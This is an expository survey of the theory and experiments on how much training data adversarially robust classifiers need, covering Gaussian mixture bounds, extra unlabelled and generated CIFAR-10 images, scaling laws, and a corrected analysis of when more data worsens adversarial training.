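The sample mean also has a weakness that more data can't fix. As n grows, its weights approach μ, the weights of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which usually aren't the best robust weights under an ℓ∞ attack. In the Gaussian example with a million coordinates, the sample mean's robust accuracy at ε = 1.25 stays at 50% even with unlimited data, while the optimal robust classifier makes almost no mistakes.

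Dan and colleagues therefore built a learner that does approach the optimal robust classifier. It estimates both μ and Σ from the data and puts the estimates into the formula for the optimal robust weights, with ẑ as the best shift for the estimated mixture:

ŵ = Σ̂^(-1)(μ̂ - ẑ)

For independent noise of known, equal size and an ℓ∞ attack, this amounts to soft-thresholding the sample mean. They compared the two learners in 50 dimensions with an attack budget of ε = 0.1. One coordinate had a strong signal, and the other 49 had means of 0.1, equal to the budget. As the number of samples grew, the error of the sample mean levelled off above the lowest possible robust error, while the error of their learner kept falling towards it. If the strong coordinate has mean 0.6 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the formulas imply that the error of the sample mean stays 6.4 percentage points above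 the minimum, however many samples it is given.

They measured the excess robust error, meaning the robust error minus the lowest one possible for the distribution. Write r for the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the class means in units of noise after the best shift. The excess robust error of their learner is at most of order

r · exp(-r²/8) · d/n

and for every learner there is a mixture with the same r on which the excess is at least of order exp(-r²/8)·d/n, up to a correction in the exponent that becomes relatively small for large r. The conference version by Dan and colleagues gives the exponent as r²/2, which is the same rate if r is half the distance between the means instead of the whole distance.

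The d/n factor in the rate comes from estimation error, which rotates the weight vector by an angle of order √(d/n). Accuracy is flat at its maximum, so a small rotation reduces it in proportion to the square of the angle. The factor exp(-r²/8) is proportional to the density of attacked inputs at the decision boundary. When few inputs lie near the boundary, tilting it slightly changes few predictions.

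To prove the lower bound, Dan and colleagues start from an ordinary mixture with signal-to-noise ratio r and move its means apart by exactly as much as an adversary can undo. Any classifier's excess robust error on the new mixture is at least its excess standard error on the original. Robust learning at an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio of r is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning at an ordinary ratio of r, for which statisticians already had a lower bound.

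### Comparing the robust rate with the standard one

Ordinary learning follows the same formula with the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio r₀ in place of r. An attack reduces the ratio, so the excess robust error is larger than the excess ordinary error by a factor of roughly exp((r₀² - r²)/8).

An ℓ2 attack with noise σ = 1 makes the comparison simple, because the sample mean is then a good learner for both errors. The same tilt of the boundary costs more under attack only because the attack brings more inputs close to the boundary. The factor is

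exp( ε‖μ‖₂ - ε²/2 )

With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1, it is about 12. For d = 10,000 and n = 100,000, the errors are:

| | Lowest possible error | Excess error of the sample mean | Excess as a share of the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.135% | 0.0075 points | 5.6% |
| Robust | 2.28% | 0.091 points | 4.0% |

Reducing the robust excess error to 0.0075 percentage points would take about 12 times as much data. Relative to the lowest possible error, though, the excess is slightly smaller for robust learning than for standard learning. Whether robust learning needs more data here therefore depends on whether excess error is measured in percentage points or as a fraction of the lowest possible error, which is 2.28% for robust learning and 0.135% for standard learning.

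Dan and colleagues distinguish three cases for ℓ2 attacks and unit noise. If ε‖μ‖₂ stays bounded, robust learning is slower by at most a constant factor. If it is of order log d, the factor can be a power of d, and if it is of order d, the factor can be exponential in d. The last two cases also require a μ whose length grows with d. The exponential factors concern tiny errors, however, so the robust excess error can be far larger than the standard excess error and still be negligible.

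### Where the factor √d comes from

The rates of Dan and colleagues have little practical meaning in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues. In the million-dimensional example, r₀ is about 126, so the factor exp(-r₀²/8) is about e^(-2000). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the corresponding factor is about e^(-1300). The standard and robust errors are both effectively zero by the time n is comparable to d. The √d result concerns a much earlier stage, when there are far fewer examples than dimensions and the weights are mostly noise. At that stage the total error is still falling from 50% to 1%, and the lowest possible error is irrelevant.

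The size of the gap at this early stage depends on the noise. Keeping d = 1,000,000, a Gaussian μ and ε = 0.25, the sample mean needs the following numbers of examples:

| Noise σ | Examples for 99% standard accuracy | Examples for 99% robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| 50 | 35 | 277 | 8 |
| 200 | 11,000 | 32,000 | 3 |

The ratio of the robust requirement to the standard one is largest when σ is near d^(1/4), which is about 32 here. With less noise, one example suffices for standard accuracy, and the robust requirement of about ε²σ² shrinks towards one example. With more noise, the standard requirement grows as σ⁴/d and catches up with the robust one. Schmidt and colleagues chose a scale on which one example is just enough for standard accuracy. This makes their bounds easy to state and the ratio about as large as it can be in this model.

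If the distance between the classes stays fixed while the dimension grows, the factor √d disappears. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates of mean 0.03 and noise 1, the sample mean needs about 480 examples for 95% standard accuracy and about 2,600 for 95% robust accuracy at ε = 0.01. If d grows while the class means stay three standard deviations from the boundary and the adversary can still remove a third of each coordinate's mean, both numbers grow in proportion to d and their ratio stays at about 5.5.

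The √d theorem is correct, but it applies only when the classes are so far apart that ordinary learning needs very few samples. It doesn't imply that robustness multiplies the data requirement by √d for every high-dimensional problem.

### When a perfect robust classifier exists

Two Gaussian clouds always overlap, so some error is unavoidable. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) instead study separated data, where some linear classifier is right on every input even under attack. They restate the results of Dan and colleagues to show why those don't cover this case. In the restated form, the excess error is roughly the lowest possible error multiplied by d/n, for both standard and robust error. The gap between the two excess errors therefore comes from the difference between the two lowest possible errors, which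 are both zero on separated data.

Learning a robust linear classifier can still take on the order of d times as many samples as learning a standard one, where d is the dimension of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider distributions in which the Euclidean diameter of the data is at most a constant times the margin, the distance from the data to the best boundary. With n training samples, the classifier with the widest margin on those samples has an expected standard error of at most order 1/n, whatever the dimension. But for every algorithm that learns a linear classifier, and every n, some distribution in this family gives an expected robust error of at least order d/n. This lower bound holds for every ℓp attack with p above 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

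The construction places the data on d parallel line segments. Each segment has negative inputs at one end and positive inputs at the other, with an empty gap between them whose position varies by segment. The gaps are exactly wide enough for the perturbation budget, so the only perfect robust boundary passes through the middle of all d gaps. An ordinary classifier's boundary only has to pass somewhere through each gap.

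To locate the middle of a gap, a learner needs examples close to the gap's edges. If n examples are spread over d segments, each segment gets about n/d of them, and the example closest to the edge is typically a fraction d/n of the segment's length away from it. The learner misplaces the boundary by about that much, and a similar fraction of inputs becomes vulnerable.

The difficulty disappears when the classes are further apart than the budget requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use an adversarial version of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm for linear classifiers. It goes through the examples once and moves each to its worst position within the budget. If the current weights misclassify the moved example, the algorithm adds it to the weights, multiplied by its label. Let γ be the margin that remains after every input has moved as far as it can, and D the diameter of the data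 including all allowed perturbations, both in Euclidean length. The expected robust error is then at most of order

(D/γ)² / n

The dimension d doesn't appear explicitly in this bound, but the diameter D can depend on it. An ℓ∞ budget of ε can increase D by up to 2ε√d, so the number of examples is independent of d only if γ grows along with D.

The bound requires a linear classifier that is perfect under attack. Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels lie much further apart than the usual attack budgets, but these distances don't guarantee that such a classifier exists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the upper bound to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a nonlinear transformation of the input. The extended bound depends on the margin after this transformation, which the distances between the original images don't determine.

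### Gaps wider than √d

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the gap between standard and robust learning could exceed √d when a good robust classifier exists. The line-segment example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives a gap of a factor of d, even for linear classifiers. This gap appears only for distributions that are easy to learn without an adversary, so a traditional worst-case analysis would miss it. Such an analysis measures how many examples are enough for every possible distribution, and for linear classifiers that number grows in proportion to d with or without an adversary.

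Other settings have even wider gaps. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks (2022)* describes an earlier result for inputs of d bits, where the adversary may flip k of them. Robust learning can then require a number of examples exponential in k²/d. Flipping about √d bits adds only a constant factor, but flipping a tenth of all bits makes the number exponential in d. This result isn't directly comparable with the Gaussian bounds, because predictions on altered inputs are compared with those inputs' own true labels, not with the labels of the originals.

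*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that some families of classifiers cannot be learned robustly from any finite number of examples. Part of the difficulty comes from requiring the classifier to withstand every perturbation in the budget. If it is allowed to fail on a small fraction of them, some families need no more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning, however small that fraction is.

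## Whether a shortage of data explains fragile networks

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 might have too few images to train a standard network to be robust. They proved such a shortage for Gaussian data only, so the evidence for real images comes from experiments. Training on more images usually makes networks more robust. But some of the largest gains came from artificial images made by generators trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and the theorem can't explain those gains.

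### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, the best published figure in 2018. It scored about 87% on clean test images. The network was therefore large enough to resist attacks on images it had seen, but much of this resistance didn't carry over to new ones. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% under attack, with little difference between training and test images.

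They then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it without an attack. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show standard accuracy levelling off well before robust accuracy. These results cover only adversarial training with particular networks, so they can't show that every algorithm would need as many images, as the theorem establishes for Gaussian data.

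Another experiment tested the idea that prior knowledge can replace data. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding them should remove small perturbations, as in the Bernoulli model. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with two fixed functions of each pixel value x:

max(x - ε, 0) and max(x - (1 - ε), 0)

If an adversary raises a black pixel from 0 to ε, both outputs stay at zero, so attacks on the black background have no effect. With this layer, networks needed far fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, adding it to an ordinary network gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, without adversarial training. The layer didn't make the network more expressive, since the original network could have learned the same functions. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference.

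### What the theorem predicts for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, √d is about 55, but the predicted factor also depends on the budget and on how many examples ordinary learning needs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate the result for a mixture in which ordinary learning needs n₀ examples to get the error down to about a third. Robust learning then needs more by a factor of roughly

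ε² √(d/n₀)

where ε is measured relative to a typical coordinate of μ. The factor shrinks as n₀ grows, and the result applies only when d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.5, n₀ has to be well below 192.

The formulas for the sample mean give concrete numbers. Let d = 3,072, draw μ from a standard Gaussian, and choose the noise so that ordinary learning needs either 1 or 500 examples for 67% accuracy:

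| Examples for 67% standard accuracy | Examples for 67% robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Examples for 67% robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 4,600 |

The gap looks much larger on CIFAR-10. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary classifiers whose accuracy rose from about 52% with 500 images to about 93% with 20,000. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) needed all 50,000 training images to get 50% accuracy under attack. That is about 100 times as many images for a similar accuracy, though the networks differ.

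In the Gaussian model, robust learning can need 100 times as many examples as ordinary learning even when ordinary learning needs 500, but only with ε at about 0.72. When ε is above 0.75, the sample mean can't reach 67% robust accuracy with any amount of data. A hundredfold gap would therefore mean the classifier is close to a limit that more data can't remove.

None of this is a serious forecast for photographs, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, networks aren't linear, and individual pixels are probably the wrong coordinates. The theorem shows that a large gap between standard and robust learning is possible, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap on CIFAR-10.

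### Why the extra data don't need labels

A classifier resists an attack on an input if it is right about the clean input and no allowed perturbation changes its answer. So

robust error ≤ standard error + P(some perturbation within the budget changes the prediction)

Only the standard error involves labels, so a learner can estimate and reduce the second term using unlabelled inputs. In adversarially trained networks, the second term is usually the larger one.

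In the Gaussian mixture, a rough classifier trained on a few labelled examples can predict labels for many new points. The learner multiplies each new point by its predicted label and uses the average of the results as the weights of a new classifier. Each product is μ plus noise if the predicted label is correct, and -μ plus noise if it is wrong. If two thirds of the predictions are correct, the average is about μ/3 plus noise that shrinks as points are added. The factor of 1/3 doesn't affect the new classifier's predictions, because they depend only on the direction of the weights.

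The guesses depend partly on the noise, because the rough classifier makes its mistakes on points whose noise lies along its weights. This adds an error of length at most about 0.8σ, which is negligible when √d is much larger than σ.

Carmon and colleagues prove that this procedure needs only as many labels as ordinary learning. It needs more unlabelled points than the fully labelled case needs labelled examples, but only by a constant factor, which is 72 in their proofs. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, the actual factor is much smaller, because a classifier trained on one labelled example labels 99.997% of points correctly, which makes an unlabelled point practically as useful as a labelled one.

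Zhai and colleagues instead find the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, which is close to the line through μ and -μ, and use one labelled example to decide which end is positive. Their proof requires on the order of d unlabelled points, while Uesato and colleagues' proof for guessed labels requires on the order of ε²√d.

The method still works when some of the unlabelled data are irrelevant, but it needs more data. Carmon and colleagues show that if only a share α of the unlabelled points come from the mixture and the rest are pure noise, the number of relevant points must grow by a factor of 1/α. If half the points are irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant points and four times as many points in total.

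### Extra photographs

Several groups tried this on images in 2019. Some experiments hid the labels of part of the training set, and others added new images. The table gives results from three of the groups:

| Experiment | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Robust accuracy without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues | 5,000 | 45,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues | 10,000 | 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% |
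| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 50,000 | 500,000 | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| SVHN, Carmon and colleagues | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% |

The attacks differ between rows, and the SVHN budget was 4/255 instead of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

Labels mattered little, as the theory suggests, at least with a good training method. When Uesato and colleagues restored the 32,000 hidden labels, robust accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.5%. On SVHN, true labels for the extra images added 0.4 points. Even when the classifier that guessed the labels was wrong 48% of the time, the unlabelled images still improved robust accuracy by 6.3 points over the best method without them. The method of Zhai and colleagues gained much less from the same kind of data. With 10,000 labels, it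 recovered 5 of the 12.5 points that labelling all the data would have added.

Carmon and colleagues took the 500,000 photographs for their larger CIFAR-10 experiment from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web images from which CIFAR-10 itself comes. Most of that collection shows other things, so they used a classifier to pick out images that looked like the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Ordinary training on the enlarged set gave 0% robust accuracy, so the extra data didn't improve robustness without adversarial training. Standard methods of varying the labelled images, such as cutting out random patches, gave almost no gain. Guaranteed accuracy, which doesn't depend on how good the attacks are, also rose with the extra data, from 58.6% to 63.8% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255.

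Uesato and colleagues used the same collection, with less encouraging results. With 200,000 extra images, robust accuracy was 5.1 points above TRADES under the weaker of two attacks but only 0.8 points above it under the stronger one. With 500,000 images, robust accuracy under the stronger attack was 3.6 points below TRADES. They attribute the drop to the larger set containing more images that don't belong to the ten classes. They selected images differently from Carmon and colleagues, which may explain why 500,000 images helped in one study and hurt in the other.

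They also found that networks trained on the larger sets were no longer robust even on their training images. The original CIFAR-10 network had fit its training set but failed on test images, and after data was added, the problem became network size. With the 200,000-image set, a 34-layer network reached 53.4% under the stronger attack, a 70-layer network 55.0% and a 106-layer network 56.3%. TRADES had reached 52.6%, so most of the gain over it came from making the network deeper.

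The returns from adding data also diminish. In the fully labelled runs of Zhai and colleagues, going from 5,000 to 10,000 images added 7 points of robust accuracy, and going from 10,000 to 50,000 added about 5 points per doubling. The half million photographs that Carmon and colleagues used added about 2 points per doubling.

### Generated images

Later work replaced photographs with images from generative models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) credit Gowal and colleagues (2021), among others, with showing that large generated datasets help, and Wang and colleagues (2023) with showing that more realistic images help more. Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% with the network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard,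 and 71.7% with another network trained only on generated images.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that CIFAR-10 contains too little information. The generators learned from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so their output contains no new observations. In the Gaussian mixture, such output would be useless, because a generator fitted to n examples would produce points centred on the sample mean, and averaging those points would just give back the sample mean.

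The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every algorithm, including one that builds a generator and trains on its output. If 50,000 images had been too few for any algorithm to get far above 50% robust accuracy, no generator could have helped. So the images contained enough information for more than 70%, and ordinary adversarial training failed to extract it. Part of the missing information may have come from the design of the generators, which suits natural images. Schmidt and colleagues allowed for this when they suggested that prior knowledge could get around their bound.

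The remaining, weaker claim is that adversarial training, as people usually run it, needs far more examples than CIFAR-10 has. Schmidt and colleagues worded their suspicion about CIFAR-10 roughly this way, referring to training "a standard convolutional network".

### Different results from the same data

If the training method wastes information, changing it should help without any new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that stopping training early does help. During long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They call this robust overfitting, and ordinary networks rarely suffer much from training for too long. Stopping near the peak matched the gains of almost every refinement of adversarial training that researchers had proposed by then.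 An experiment will therefore overstate the benefit of extra data if the network trained without them continues past its peak.

The attack used in training also matters. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four methods that save time by attacking each training image in a single step. With the same network, the same CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%, 35.8%, 41.7% and 42.4%. The network with 0% had the highest standard accuracy, 84.9%. Its resistance to real attacks collapsed almost completely, which distinguishes this failure from robust overfitting. Zhai and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they cut the training attack from seven steps to one: robust accuracy with 5,000 labels dropped from 33.5% to 0.1%.

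Network design can also improve robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a small addition to a ResNet-18 raised its accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points on CIFAR-10, while modestly reducing its clean accuracy. This gain is similar to the one from half a million photographs, though the baselines and attacks differ.

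None of these changes has brought a network trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images close to 74%. The best results combine better training with more images and larger networks.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data, network size and image quality. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images from generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

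loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E increase as the generated images become less realistic. The formula implies that more data alone will eventually stop helping, because A/N^α stays the same unless the network grows. With realistic images, it is most efficient to increase N and D at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.6%.

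E is the loss that remains with unlimited data and an unlimited network. For perfectly realistic images, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the 73.7% network took somewhat more than 10²¹. The 90% estimate is an extrapolation over almost nine orders of magnitude, and a slightly different curve could give a different limit.

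A small study with people gave some independent support. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed, 26% of the test set, and showed the attacked versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4. Assuming all the other images would be classified correctly, average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5% for the people and 85.3% for GPT-4.

Of the 2,629 images, 727 counted as invalid because too few of the four people could identify the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. One attacked image of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to people. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

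If this is right, more data can't raise the ceiling, because the ceiling comes from keeping the original label even when the attack has changed what the image shows. The same thing happens in the Gaussian mixture when the budget is large enough. The finding also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument from the distances between images, because an attack within the usual budget can apparently produce an image that people put in another class.

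The match between the two figures of about 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the human figure comes from only three people, all from the same research team. The attack was also aimed at the network, so 90.5% doesn't measure human accuracy under attacks designed to fool humans. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet, but also work in which larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

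Even a ceiling near 90% would account for only a minority of current failures. The other 1,902 images that the network misclassified, 19% of the test set, were still recognisable by the study's criterion.

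## When more training data makes an adversarially trained classifier worse

Extra training data usually helps adversarial training, but Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) argue in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that in the Gaussian mixture, an adversarially trained classifier can get worse on unaltered inputs as its training set grows. This does happen when the budget ε is larger than the means of some coordinates. For smaller budgets, their proof relies on an incorrect formula, and the effect disappears once the formula is corrected.

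### Adversarial training with a linear loss

Min and colleagues consider ℓ∞ attacks on coordinates with independent noise. Their loss for an input is -y⟨w,x⟩, so a higher score for the correct class always means a lower loss. Larger weights could lower this loss without limit, so they limit each weight's absolute value to W.

As with other losses, the attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖₁. Let u be the sample mean, the average of each training input multiplied by its label. Adversarial training then solves

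maximise over |w_j| ≤ W: Σ_j ( u_j w_j - ε|w_j| )

Each coordinate has its own term, so the learner can choose each weight separately. If |u_j| is above ε, each unit of weight with the same sign as u_j adds |u_j| - ε to the sum, so the best weight is the largest allowed, W·sign(u_j). If |u_j| is below ε, any nonzero weight makes the sum smaller, so the best weight is zero.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, give a different solution, which Min and colleagues reuse:

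w_j = W · sign( u_j - ε·sign(u_j) )

The two solutions agree when |u_j| is above ε. When |u_j| is below ε, the published formula gives the coordinate full weight with the wrong sign. Take u_j = 0.5, ε = 0.8 and W = 1. The published weight is -1, which makes the quantity to be maximised -0.5 - 0.8 = -1.3. A weight of 1 gives -0.3 and a weight of zero gives 0, so the published weight is the worst available.

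The formula is wrong because it requires the adversary to push each coordinate's mean towards zero by ε, whatever weights the learner chooses. When a weight is reversed, the adversary does more damage by pushing that coordinate's mean away from zero.

### The three published regimes

Min and colleagues measure the average linear loss on fresh, unaltered inputs. From the published formula they derive three kinds of behaviour, depending on the ratio of ε to the class mean μ_j of a coordinate:

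- With a weak adversary, the loss falls with every added example. This holds when ε is below some fraction δ₁ of the smallest mean.
- With a medium adversary, the loss falls, rises and falls again. This holds when ε is below the smallest mean but above a fraction δ₂ of the largest, provided that μ_j/σ_j is the same for all coordinates.
- With a strong adversary, where ε is at least as large as the largest mean, the loss rises once there are enough examples.

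The proof shows that δ₁ and δ₂ lie between 0 and 1 but doesn't give their values. If all coordinates are alike, the formula puts the switch from weak to medium at a ratio of about 0.70. As the ratio approaches 1, the stage in which the loss rises becomes arbitrarily long.

Their simulations use one coordinate with mean 1 and noise 2. With W = 1, the lowest possible loss is -1, a weight of zero gives 0, and a weight of -1 gives 1. The published formula gives these average losses:

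| Examples | Weak, ε = 0.5 | Medium, ε = 0.9 | Strong, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.36 | -0.31 | -0.21 |
| 4 | -0.57 | -0.34 | 0.08 |
| 16 | -0.73 | -0.20 | 0.64 |
| 100 | -0.99 | -0.38 | 0.99 |
| 400 | -1.00 | -0.68 | 1.00 |

Min and colleagues explain the medium regime by saying that more data helps the learner estimate the distribution but also gives the adversary more examples to corrupt. A simpler explanation may be that more data can make the sample mean more likely to fall between 0 and ε, where the formula reverses the weight. At ε = 0.9, the probability of this is 17% for one example, 40% for 16 and 16% for 400. The sample mean is usually far from this range with one example and just above it with 400.

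### The same coordinate with the correct weight

Setting the weight to zero whenever |u_j| is below ε changes the losses to the following, with ordinary training for comparison:

| Examples | Ordinary training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.38 | -0.37 | -0.35 | -0.30 |
| 4 | -0.68 | -0.62 | -0.51 | -0.30 |
| 16 | -0.95 | -0.84 | -0.58 | -0.16 |
| 100 | -1.00 | -0.99 | -0.69 | -0.01 |
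| 400 | -1.00 | -1.00 | -0.84 | 0.00 |

The medium regime no longer occurs. The average weight is W times the difference between the probability that u_j is above ε and the probability that it is below -ε. When ε is at most μ_j, more data never lowers the first probability and always lowers the second, so each increase in n raises the average weight and lowers the loss.

In the strong regime, more data still makes the classifier worse, but by less than the published formula implies. At ε = 1.5, the loss is lowest with two examples and then rises towards 0, whereas under the published formula it rises to 1. With few examples, the sample mean sometimes exceeds ε by chance, and the learner then uses a coordinate that helps on clean inputs. As the number of examples grows, the sample mean settles below ε, where the true mean lies, and the learner drops the coordinate. Accuracy on clean inputs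 falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while a reversed weight would have lowered it to 31%.

### A gap that widens while both classifiers improve

Chen and colleagues measure the difference in linear test loss between the adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one trained on the same data. They prove that this gap can widen as n grows. Correcting the weights halves the gap at every n but doesn't change where it rises and falls, so the correction affects their result less than it affects the medium regime.

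In the example, the gap at ε = 0.9 is 0.03 with one training example, 0.38 with 16 and 0.16 with 400. It widens until there are about 24 training examples and then closes. When ε is at least μ_j, the gap keeps widening as training examples are added.

The gap between the two classifiers can widen while both improve. Between one and 16 examples at ε = 0.9, the adversarially trained classifier improves from -0.35 to -0.58, while the ordinary one improves from -0.38 to -0.95. When the true mean is 1, the adversarially trained classifier needs more data because it has to learn whether the mean is above 0.9, while the ordinary one only has to learn its sign.

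### What the loss and the weight bound contribute

Min and colleagues say they included the strong regime mainly for completeness, because perturbations in practice are usually smaller than the signal. But the comparison is between the perturbation budget and the mean of each coordinate, and a budget can be far below the strongest mean while exceeding thousands of weak ones. Their theorem doesn't cover this mixed case.

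The earlier example, with one coordinate of mean 2 and 10,000 of mean 0.05, all with noise 1, is a mixed case when ε = 0.06. The table below uses the correct solution with W = 1. In the last two columns, the limit is on the Euclidean length of the weight vector instead of on each weight.

| Examples | Linear test loss, each weight limited | Standard accuracy, each weight limited | Standard accuracy, length limited | Robust accuracy, length limited |
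|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | -164 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 16% |
| 1,000 | -190 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 87% |
| 10,000 | -81 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| 100,000 | -2.4 | 80% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Unlimited | -2 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.4% |

More data lowers standard accuracy here, but the linear loss greatly overstates the harm. As the training set grows from 1,000 examples to an unlimited number, the loss rises from -190 to -2, while accuracy falls by only 2.2 percentage points. Dropping thousands of coordinates shrinks the scores, which raises the linear loss even when the predictions stay correct.

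The drop to 80% at 100,000 examples comes from the bound on each weight. By chance, about eight weak coordinates still have sample means above ε, and each gets the same weight as the strong coordinate. They add a lot of noise and almost no signal. If the length of the weight vector is limited instead, the same linear loss produces the soft-thresholded sample mean that Dan and colleagues used. Coordinates whose sample means barely exceed ε then get tiny weights, and the drop disappears.

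That leaves the conflict between accuracy and robustness, which exists even when the distribution is known. A training set of 1,000 examples is too small to show which coordinates are fragile, so the classifier keeps many of them and scores well on clean inputs. With more data it drops them, which lowers standard accuracy by about 2 points and raises robust accuracy from 87% to 97.4%. Since the classifier was trained for robustness, it seems odd to say that the extra data hurt it.

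### The Manhattan model

Min and colleagues analysed a second model under 0-1 loss, which counts wrong predictions, to show that their regimes do not arise only from the linear loss. The data in this Manhattan model are 2N points in the plane, arranged in N columns. Each column has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height -μ, with μ below 1/4. The classifier is a step function that sets a boundary height for each column and predicts +1 above it. Among all boundaries with the lowest robust training error, the learner picks the one closest to height zero overall.

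Suppose the training set contains a positive point at height μ in some column. Protecting this point against an attack of size ε requires a boundary no higher than μ - ε in that column. If ε is below 2μ, that height is still above the negative point at -μ, so the classifier gets both points right. If ε is above 2μ, the boundary drops below the negative point, so the classifier gets that point wrong even without an attack. In columns with no training points, the boundary stays at zero and both predictions are correct.

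So for ε between 2μ and 1/2, every newly visited column adds an error:

standard error = ½ · ( 1 - (1 - 1/N)^n )

Min and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ in their proof, but this doesn't affect their conclusion. With 100 columns, the error is 4.8% after 10 examples, 32% after 100 and almost 50% after 1,000. The error is always zero below 2μ, and the model has no medium regime.

This shows, as Min and colleagues intended, that the effect doesn't require a linear loss. However, the tie-breaking rule favours the correct boundary before any data arrive, so the learner starts with a perfect classifier and training can only move it away from that boundary. Min and colleagues call the model highly simplified and don't claim that it resembles real problems.

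### Other losses

The medium regime does appear in another experiment by Min and colleagues that doesn't use the faulty formula. They took a single Gaussian coordinate with mean 1 and noise 1, and let the learner choose a threshold above which it predicts +1. Training minimised the number of errors under attack. For ε up to 0.5, test error fell with more data after the first three examples. For ε between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell, and for ε above 1 it kept rising. They saw this whether they broke ties between equally good thresholds at random or chose the threshold closest to zero.

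This probably happens because a strong attack leaves different thresholds with similar robust errors. At ε = 0.9, the attack leaves the class means at ±0.1. A threshold at zero then has a robust error of 46%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. A small training set doesn't reliably show that difference, so training often picks a threshold near one end of the data, and the ends move outwards as the set grows. The threshold moves back towards zero only with a larger set.

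With a single weight and no threshold, the logistic loss doesn't produce a medium regime. At a weight of zero, the slope of the adversarial training loss in the positive direction is L'(0)(u - ε), where L'(0) is negative. Because the loss is convex, the learned weight is positive only if u is above ε and, by symmetry, negative only if u is below -ε. The predictions therefore match those of the corrected linear solution. For mean 1, noise 2 and ε = 0.9, average accuracy rises steadily from 57% with one example to 61% with 16 and 66% with 400, towards a maximum of 69%. The same argument applies to the hinge loss.

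Min and colleagues also trained a support vector machine on two coordinates with mean 1 and noise 1, and measured the hinge loss on clean inputs. This loss fell with more data at small budgets but rose at ε = 0.7, which is below the class mean. A higher hinge loss doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, though. The two coordinates are interchangeable, so with unlimited data the learner gives them equal weight. At ε = 0.7 that weight is still positive, which makes the classifier the most accurate possible for these data. The hinge loss probably rose because adversarial training shrank the weights.

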